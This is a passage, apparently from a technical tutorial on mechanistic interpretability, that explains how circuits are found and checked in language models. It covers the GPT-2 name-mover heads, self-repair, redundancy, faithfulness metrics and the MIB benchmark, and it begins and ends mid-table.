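|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" through the word after it |
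| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Help to produce the answer when the name movers are disabled |

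Zhang and Nanda found seven of these in their sweep. The sweep could not detect the previous token heads, because those act at "and", before the two prompts differ. The backup heads appear only after a researcher disables all three name movers, and disabling them lowers the logit difference by just 5%. Wang and colleagues then kept the eight heads that had direct effects above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and were not already in another class. Only four of the eight closely resemble the original name movers.

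Wang and colleagues also missed three heads in their first pass, because they followed only the S-inhibition heads' values. They found heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 when they patched into the keys. They labelled these heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less tidy. Head 0.10 did not behave as a duplicate token head on the random sequences, but on ordinary web text it attended to the earlier copy when the current token was a repeated name.

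The study deliberately left the MLPs out of its explanation. Disabling any single MLP after the first had little effect, but disabling all of them reversed the model's preference, taking the logit difference to −1.1. The MLPs must therefore contribute something important that the 26 heads do not explain. Wang and colleagues also did not establish how the induction heads produce a position signal, or what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

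#### Does the mechanism apply to other prompts?

If the model relies on detecting a repeat, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the increase. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

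Nanda criticises the work for being specific to one kind of sentence, since the same heads might do something different elsewhere. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested this on Colored Objects, a task that asks for the colour of one object in a list. The two tasks shared about 78% of their most important heads, though part of the circuit was inactive on Colored Objects. Making the inactive part behave more like it does on the names task raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the change affected later heads as expected from the names circuit. This is good evidence that the inhibition heads and name movers form a reusable mechanism, at least for choosing between items in a prompt.

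### Inside an MLP layer

An MLP has no attention pattern to read, so researchers split it into smaller units and study what activates each one. They can use the neurons themselves or features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe each activation with a small number of active features. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

features = g(W (x − b₁) + b₂)

where W, b₁ and b₂ are learned and g is a nonlinear function that leaves most features at or near zero. A second step rebuilds x from the features. The rebuilt version is never perfect, so a circuit made of features has a leftover error that nobody can interpret directly.

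Many researchers adopted autoencoders because they believed single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured the result on 40 new pairs.

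Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the individual numbers in the MLP's output vector, which earlier comparisons had used. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives each neuron a distinct role, unlike the numbers in the output vector. When they ranked the neurons with RelP, about 200 were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those made from autoencoder features.

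They also looked for connections between neurons, using the gradient of one neuron's activation with respect to another's. Blocking the gradient through the MLPs in between leaves only the direct effect, much as freezing heads does in path patching. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed around 100,000 connections, far too many to read one by one, to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour.

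#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model might retrieve "Texas" as an intermediate step or go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". They worked in three stages.

First, the researchers ranked the neurons and kept those responsible for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers. This left 257 neurons, not counting 12 that they excluded by hand.

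Arora and colleagues used an automated system's descriptions of what activates each neuron. For each neuron, a language model had written 20 candidate descriptions, and the system had chosen the one that best allowed a second model to predict the neuron's activations. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

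The groups match those from an earlier study of a different model. Arora and colleagues call this match striking, but they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, partly for the neurons' descriptions, so some resemblance is unsurprising. The descriptions are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

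The third stage tested the groups causally by multiplying their activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, as it should if those neurons represent the intermediate step. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. Scaling the "state" group did not change it, even though its neurons had high attribution scores and sensible descriptions.

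To test whether a neuron has the same role across prompts, Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. This was neuron 8079 in layer 23, with the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". For most of the questions, changing this one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model evidently still computed the state, and only the step from the state to its capital failed.

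### From a jump between two layers to gate and router heads

A 2026 study applied the same sequence of steps to a less familiar task. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked how a model can report a change that researchers have made to its own activations. Their prompt lists ten labelled words. On some runs they add a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one of the words:

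new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × v

Here h is the original activation, v is the concept's direction and α sets the strength. The model has to name the affected position or answer "none". The text is the same whichever answer is correct, and only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't get clues from what it has already written.

Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B named the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These rates are for concepts that Zou and colleagues had selected because the models detected them well. Random vectors of the same size gave at most 7% in a test with digit labels, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the models' accuracy.

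#### Locating the layer and the router heads

Zou and colleagues first grouped the activations at the last token into ten clusters at each layer and checked how well the clusters matched the ten positions. In every model the match improved sharply between two adjacent layers, at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. Several layers earlier, runs in which the model would output a position had already begun to separate from runs in which it would output "none". This suggested looking for two mechanisms in different layers.

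They then patched every head in turn, replacing its output at the last token with its output from a run without the added vector. Most heads had almost no effect on accuracy. In each model, the largest drops came from patching one or two heads in exactly the layer where the clusters had appeared: 24.29 and 24.31 in Qwen, 17.24 in Llama, and 29.1 and 29.11 in Gemma. Zou and colleagues call these router heads.

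The attention patterns showed where the router heads get their information. Adding the vector made them attend more to the token just after the affected word. To test whether this determines the answer, Zou and colleagues forced the heads to attend to the token after a different word:

| Model's answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position the heads were forced to read | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
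| The position with the added vector | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
| Another position | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| None | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

The router heads largely determine the reported position in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, other components must also carry it.

#### Finding the gate heads

For the earlier decision, whether to report anything, Zou and colleagues searched for a group of heads that work together. They trained a mask to choose exactly 32 heads from the layers before the jump. One mask looked for heads that make the model report a change when there is none, and another for heads that stop it from reporting a real one. The two masks shared 16 to 18 heads, depending on the model. Zou and colleagues call the selected heads gate heads:

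| Run | Measure | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector added | Reports a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Same, with gate heads patched from a run with a vector | Reports a position | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Vector added | Answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same, with gate heads patched from a run without a vector | Answers "none" | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
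| Same, with router heads also held at values from a run with a vector | Answers "none" | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

The last row shows that when the gate heads are off, restoring the router heads' location information brings back few of the model's reports.

The evidence is weaker for individual gate heads than for the routers. Masks with 16 or fewer heads did little better than random heads from the same layers, and a 32-head mask covers a quarter of the heads searched in Llama and Gemma. The results support a group effect in those layers more than any particular list of heads.

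Zou and colleagues also combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with it at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of cases and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. This fits the proposed division of roles, although the training method encouraged that division. While training the first mask, the researchers had fixed the router heads' attention on the correct position, so the mask could work without selecting heads that carry the location.

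#### What the gate heads read

The name movers in GPT-2 small depend on changes to their queries. To see whether the same is true of the gate heads, Zou and colleagues split the change in each attention score into two parts:

change in score = (change in key · new query + old key · change in query) / √d

where d is the length of the query vector. They made a similar split for the head's output, separating changes in the values from changes in the attention weights. They then removed one part at a time from the gate heads and measured how often the model named the right position, this time with digit labels only:

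| Removed from the gate heads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Effect of changed queries | 43.6% | 67.3% | 83.1% |
| Effect of changed keys | 32.1% | 65.4% | 58.2% |
| Effect of changed attention weights | 38.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Effect of changed values | 4.4% | 54.3% | 13.9% |

Unlike the name movers, the gate heads depend mainly on changes at the positions they read from. The values matter most, so the heads work more by moving altered content to the last token than by attending to different positions. In Llama, removing any one part left accuracy above 54%, which suggests that much of the model's ability to locate the change does not depend on these 32 heads.

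The same split helps explain why the models detect some concepts better than others. For concepts that the models located accurately, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for concepts they located poorly. But the gate heads' queries responded to that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly, because the queries and the change pointed in more similar directions. Zou and colleagues did not alter this alignment directly, so they have shown that it correlates with better detection but not that it causes it.

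## Tasks that are computed in several places at once

A sweep that tests one component at a time can understate or miss components that can stand in for each other.

In the best-known example, from Wang and colleagues, backup heads in GPT-2 small take over when the name movers are disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Disabling the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

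Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might train it to work when parts are missing. A later study found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout.

### Measuring how much of a loss the model makes up

That study, by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, covered 1,209 factual prompts and a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's original answer:

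compensation = Σ (later layer's direct effect after the ablation − its direct effect before)

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if an attention layer there adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris", removing it would make later layers contribute 0.7 more, so the logit would fall by only 0.3. In an ablation sweep, that layer would look less important than one that adds only 0.4 but has no substitute.

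The compensation was often concentrated in a few places. In one example, disabling attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of attention in layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. Later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was disabled.

Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. That figure is not the share of the loss that the model recovered. The method also gives little information about early layers, which have large total effects but contribute almost nothing directly to the answer.

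### How general and how noisy self-repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and disabling the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

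Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of various sizes, mainly for heads in later layers. They averaged their results over the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so disabling a helpful head improved the prediction. They reject simple rules such as "late heads are repaired by 70%", so a researcher can't correct a sweep by multiplying every effect by the same factor.

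They are less worried about finding the most important components. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they would stay near the top even if self-repair hid much of their effect. Components near a cutoff are more likely to end up on the wrong side of it. Rushing and Nanda also mention, without a systematic test, that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have self-repair.

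### What makes up the loss

Self-repair does not always mean that another component has taken over the task. Part of it comes from normalisation. Disabling a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides the stream by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no later component changes its output, then

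change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor has offset more than half of the loss, although no other component has behaved differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough indication. Normalisation should matter less when the metric is a logit difference, because the rescaling then multiplies only the gap between two answers. With a gap of 3, the same 2% would restore 0.06.

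Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally work against the one that was disabled. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to an answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Disabling the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. The measured self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP, though the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

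Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition in unaltered models. In five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The strength of the correction depended on how much the earlier layer had written, so disabling that layer would also remove some of the correction.

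#### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They then changed the signal in these neurons in steps and measured the contribution of later components:

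contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the wrong one. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. Most contributions changed roughly linearly with λ, whereas a component that switched on only after a failure would contribute the same amount until the signal became weak enough, and then start to contribute more. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so those components contributed more as the signal weakened.

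On the John and Mary task, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a negative slope doesn't show that a head normally opposes the right answer. The backup heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment write the answer, and they already contributed 0.57 before the name movers were disabled and 1.68 afterward. These heads are a second place where the model does this part of the task, even if their response is gradual.

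The mechanisms can also operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M one by one. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so.

### Facts with more than one sufficient set of layers

Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy at an earlier stage of a task, where the model retrieves a fact about an entity. For each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German". They asked which layers had to process the tokens of "Angela Merkel" for the model to give the right answer.

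Their method uses two operations:

- **Lock** takes the residual stream at the entity's tokens after a chosen layer and inserts it at those tokens in every later layer. If the model still answers "German", the entity needed no further processing.
- **Isolate** passes the entity's representation through chosen layers only. The first chosen layer receives the original embedding, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The layers in between receive activations from a prompt about another entity, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English.

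Replacing the skipped activations matters because attention can copy information from the entity's representation to later tokens at any layer. If the skipped layers still contained information about Merkel, it could reach the end of the prompt, and those layers would wrongly look unnecessary.

The search first uses lock to find the earliest layer after which the entity needs no more processing. It then starts from the embedding and makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the Merkel example, lock gave layer 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produced "English", while jumping to layer 4 produced "German", so the search kept layer 4. The next jump went from layer 4 to layer 8. The search repeats this step until locking the latest output is enough to produce the right answer.

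To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but let it use layers beyond the limit that lock had found:

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average steps in the main path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
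| Prompts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in the alternative path, counting the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

A fact needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, not counting the embedding. Qwen's main paths often skipped layers, but two-thirds of Llama's used every layer up to their end. The alternative paths were much sparser, skipping an average of 6.46 layers in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen.

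A path counted as an alternative if it differed at all from the main one, so the two can share layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one produced another working path.

A model sometimes reads a fact from earlier layers as well as from the end of the main path. Hochman and colleagues took the entity's representation from the end of that path, inserted it into all later layers, and replaced everything earlier with activations from another entity. Llama then answered 55.5% of the prompts correctly, and Qwen answered 44.0%. For the remaining prompts, the models also needed information from the entity's tokens at earlier layers.

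The location of the alternative path depended partly on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the entity's own latest representation instead of another entity's, the number of steps hardly changed, but the average end of the path moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama. Their search always takes the longest jump available, so it can miss paths, which makes the 80% figure a lower bound on how often a second path exists. The figure does not measure how often the model uses one, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether these deeper layers retrieve facts in normal runs. They suggest that redundancy may help explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where tracing locates it.

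### One connection or four

Two similar tasks can differ greatly in how widely a model spreads the work. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit, left the written text alone, and checked whether the next state followed the edited value:

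effect = share of answers that follow the edited state − share that follow the original state

They did this for two sets of rules, taken from two different eight-element mathematical groups, and fine-tuned a separate model for each set. To find how the edited bit influenced the next state, they disabled 38 candidates one at a time, most of which were attention connections linking one token position to another in a single layer.

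Under the quaternion rules, disabling one connection in layer 22 reduced the effect by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035. Disabling any other candidate reduced it by at most 15%. Disabling a matched connection from a different part of the state left the effect at about 0.59, so the reduction was not a general result of blocking attention in that layer.

Under the dihedral rules, the same connection was again the strongest candidate, but it removed only 24% of the effect. Shih and colleagues then chose four connections using the single-component scan and two sets of prompts. Disabling all four removed an average of 68.7% across ten sets, and the average was almost the same on the eight sets that had played no part in the choice. On those eight sets, they also measured each connection in two ways:

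| Connection | Effect lost when disabled alone | Reduction in the joint loss when left out of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the edited bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, from the next move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the edited bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, from the edited bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four together | 0.532 | |

The separate effects add up to 0.472, slightly less than the joint loss of 0.532. The ranking changes much more than the total. Layer 23's connection is the weakest when tested alone but the second most important in the group. A researcher who kept only the top three from the sweep would have left it out, and disabling those three together would have removed only 0.274. One would expect this if the connections in layers 22 and 23 can partly substitute for each other.

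The four connections removed more of the effect than 99.6% of 1,000 random groups of four, but nearly a third of the effect remained, so other routes must carry some of it. Shih and colleagues traced the connections in only one fine-tuned model for each set of rules, so the contrast could come from the rules or from chance differences in training.

### Signs of redundancy and the tests that reveal it

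A single-component sweep can give reasons to suspect redundancy, but each has other possible explanations:

| Sign | Another possible explanation | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| A component has a large direct contribution, but disabling it changes little | Later components stop opposing it, or normalisation rescales the stream | Disable it again while holding later components at their original outputs |
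| Denoising a component restores much of the behaviour, but noising it does little damage | Its contribution depends on the corrupted prompt in some other way | Disable it together with a suspected substitute |
| Every component has a small effect, but a whole layer or group has a large one | Many components each make a small, independent contribution | Compare the group's effect with the sum of the separate effects |

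If disabling several components together does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, that suggests the components can substitute for each other. Much less damage than the sum suggests an AND arrangement, in which the task needs all of them.

Testing every pair quickly becomes expensive. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776. Gong and colleagues avoid this by disabling a known set of heads and repeating the sweep. Each remaining head gets the score

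score = size of its effect with the known heads disabled − size of its effect with them working

A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, while a backup head scores highly. For each prompt, this takes two ablation runs per head, plus two runs shared by all heads.

With the three name movers disabled, a randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. For the best score that used only the intact model, the figure was 67%. When Gong and colleagues instead disabled other groups of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and amount of damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the method was not simply detecting heads that respond to any disturbance.

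This test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by disabling the same name movers. Gong and colleagues obtained more independent evidence by disabling the name movers and freezing the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't compensate. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for freezing eight random heads, although the random result varied widely.

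The method worked less well on other mechanisms. Its scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads it selected for repeating text filled in more of the missing behaviour than random heads did, but they filled in more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

The method also requires a known set of heads to disable. If the original ablation sweep misses two groups because each compensates for the other, a researcher has to find one of them another way, such as by denoising or direct logit attribution, before a conditional sweep can find the other.

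## Testing whether the selected components account for the behaviour

Sweeps, trained masks and path patching all produce a list of components that seem to matter for a task. To check whether the list is sufficient, a researcher keeps the listed components working normally, replaces the output of everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness:

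faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

Here m is usually the logit difference, and m(empty) is its value when the researcher replaces every component's activation. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 in the full model, −3.5 when every component has its activation from a prompt with the names' roles swapped, and 2.8 when only the circuit keeps its normal activations. The faithfulness is then (2.8 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.9.

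If the circuit gave a logit difference of 4.2 instead, the score would be 1.1. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference, such as the negative name movers, so a score above 1 means the circuit differs from the model. The score also depends on the corrupted prompt. With three unrelated names, m(empty) would be about zero, and a circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 would score 0.8 instead of 0.9.

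Researchers must also decide whether to keep whole components or only particular connections between them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared the two on a copying task in five Pythia models. They first left intact only the connections that their search had selected under every condition they tested, then left intact every outgoing connection of the same components. Accuracy was higher with the second method than the first, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest.

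### Faithfulness across circuit sizes

A circuit that includes the whole model has a faithfulness of 1, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. Researchers therefore rank the components or connections, keep the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on, and plot faithfulness against size. With a good ranking, the curve gets close to 1 while the circuit is still small. A researcher who needs a single circuit can choose a cutoff on this curve. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness.

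Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare ranking methods without choosing a cutoff. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and join the points with straight lines. They then summarise this curve of faithfulness against circuit size with two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. They count a circuit made of whole components as containing all of those components' outgoing connections.

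CPR rewards finding the components that help the model answer correctly, while CMD rewards matching the model's actual preference, which also requires finding the components that hinder it. CMD is therefore the better metric for explaining the model's whole method, including its undesirable parts.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, covers four tasks: the John and Mary task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The answer to each colour question appears in the prompt, while the science questions require outside knowledge.

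Four of the models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark doesn't use every model for every task, because there is little point in looking for a circuit for a task the model can't do. GPT-2 small answers 92% of the name prompts correctly but only 6% of the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues trained a fifth model, also a transformer, to do the John and Mary task with a circuit they had specified. They could then check directly whether a method ranked that circuit's connections above the others.

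The table gives part of the original results. The first four columns of numbers show CMD. The last column shows the probability that a connection in the known circuit ranks above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen, names | Llama, colours | Llama, harder science | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
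| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging along the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
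| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with averaging along the inputs performed best overall across CPR and CMD. Its activation-based variant, plain edge attribution patching and the learned mask were competitive. Selecting whole components worked poorly, probably because each one adds so many connections to the circuit.

Exact patching was excellent for GPT-2 small but poor for Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is so slow. The method also tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of replacing thousands together when some can substitute for others.

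Scoring the methods against the known circuit ranks them differently from CMD. The overall winning method scored 0.71 against the circuit, the same as information flow routes, whose CMD was close to random on several tasks. This result comes from a single trained model, but it suggests that a method's ranking of connections can preserve behaviour well without being the best guide to which connections the model was built to use.

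The benchmark also favours methods that use matched corrupted prompts to find the circuit, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from those same prompts. In GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Most of the methods in the table score connections or components separately and then assume the top-scoring ones will work well together. Learned masks avoid this assumption, but a mask usually has one target size, so plotting the whole curve requires training many masks. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a single ranking to work at every size, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

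Each component has a learned score, which starts at zero. Every training step does the following:

1. Pick a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Give each component a mask between 0 and 1, equal to σ(score + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c is the number that makes all the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's activation mixed with its value on the corrupted prompt, in the proportion given by its mask.
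4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference in favour of the right answer.

With four components whose scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3, the masks would be:

| Budget k | c | Score 3 | Score 1 | Score −1 | Score −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.12 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A larger budget raises every mask but never changes their order. The final test keeps the top k components fully and replaces the rest entirely.

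On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a private test set, the method has an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beats the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. Earlier gains were much smaller. The *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* entry averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 on three combinations, while CMD stayed at 0.03.

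#### What a CPR of 5.6 means

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. CPR also measures area on a linear scale, although the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic one. The step from 50% to 100% of the connections therefore makes up half the area, and all circuits below 1% make up less than a hundredth.

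Four invented rankings show the consequences:

| Ranking | Faithfulness at 1% | At 10% | At 50% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers nothing until it includes the whole model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Matches the model from 1% onwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Matches the model from 10% onwards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Recovers nothing up to 10%, then triples the model's preference at 20% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.05 | 1.35 |

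The top row shows roughly how a random ordering performs. As Arora and colleagues note, it gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because the curve must rise to 1 when the circuit includes everything. Needing ten times as many connections lowers a method's CPR by only 0.07, and a ranking that is useless for small circuits can get the highest CPR by overshooting.

CPR is nearly the average height of the curve, so a score of 5.6 means that the kept connections usually favoured the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. The definitions imply that the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, much worse than a random ranking's. The training encourages this stronger preference by rewarding a larger logit difference without limit. The leaderboard result is strong evidence that the method finds connections that promote the right answer, but not that its circuits reproduce the model's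 usual behaviour.

Arora and colleagues therefore propose another measure, compactness. At each circuit size, they measure how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the corrupted prompt's answer, and they average these shares on a logarithmic scale of size. Overshooting can't raise the score above 1, and with the benchmark's ten sizes, the step from 50% to 100% would get a tenth of the weight instead of half. By this measure, Matryoshka Attribution is either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. Choosing small budgets more often during training puts it ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat. It still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than on the leaderboard.

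The new ranking differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly for MLPs, and hardly at all for attention heads. It was closer to the ranking from exact patching of single components. These results are a reason to trust a weak gradient method's MLP scores less than its head scores.

### Passing one test and failing another

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on what replaces the rest of the model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that describes CircuitKIT, apply the same formula in two ways. Their patching test gives everything outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt. Their ablation test removes it, in these experiments by setting it to zero. They found these results on the John and Mary task:

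| Model | Method that found the circuit | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
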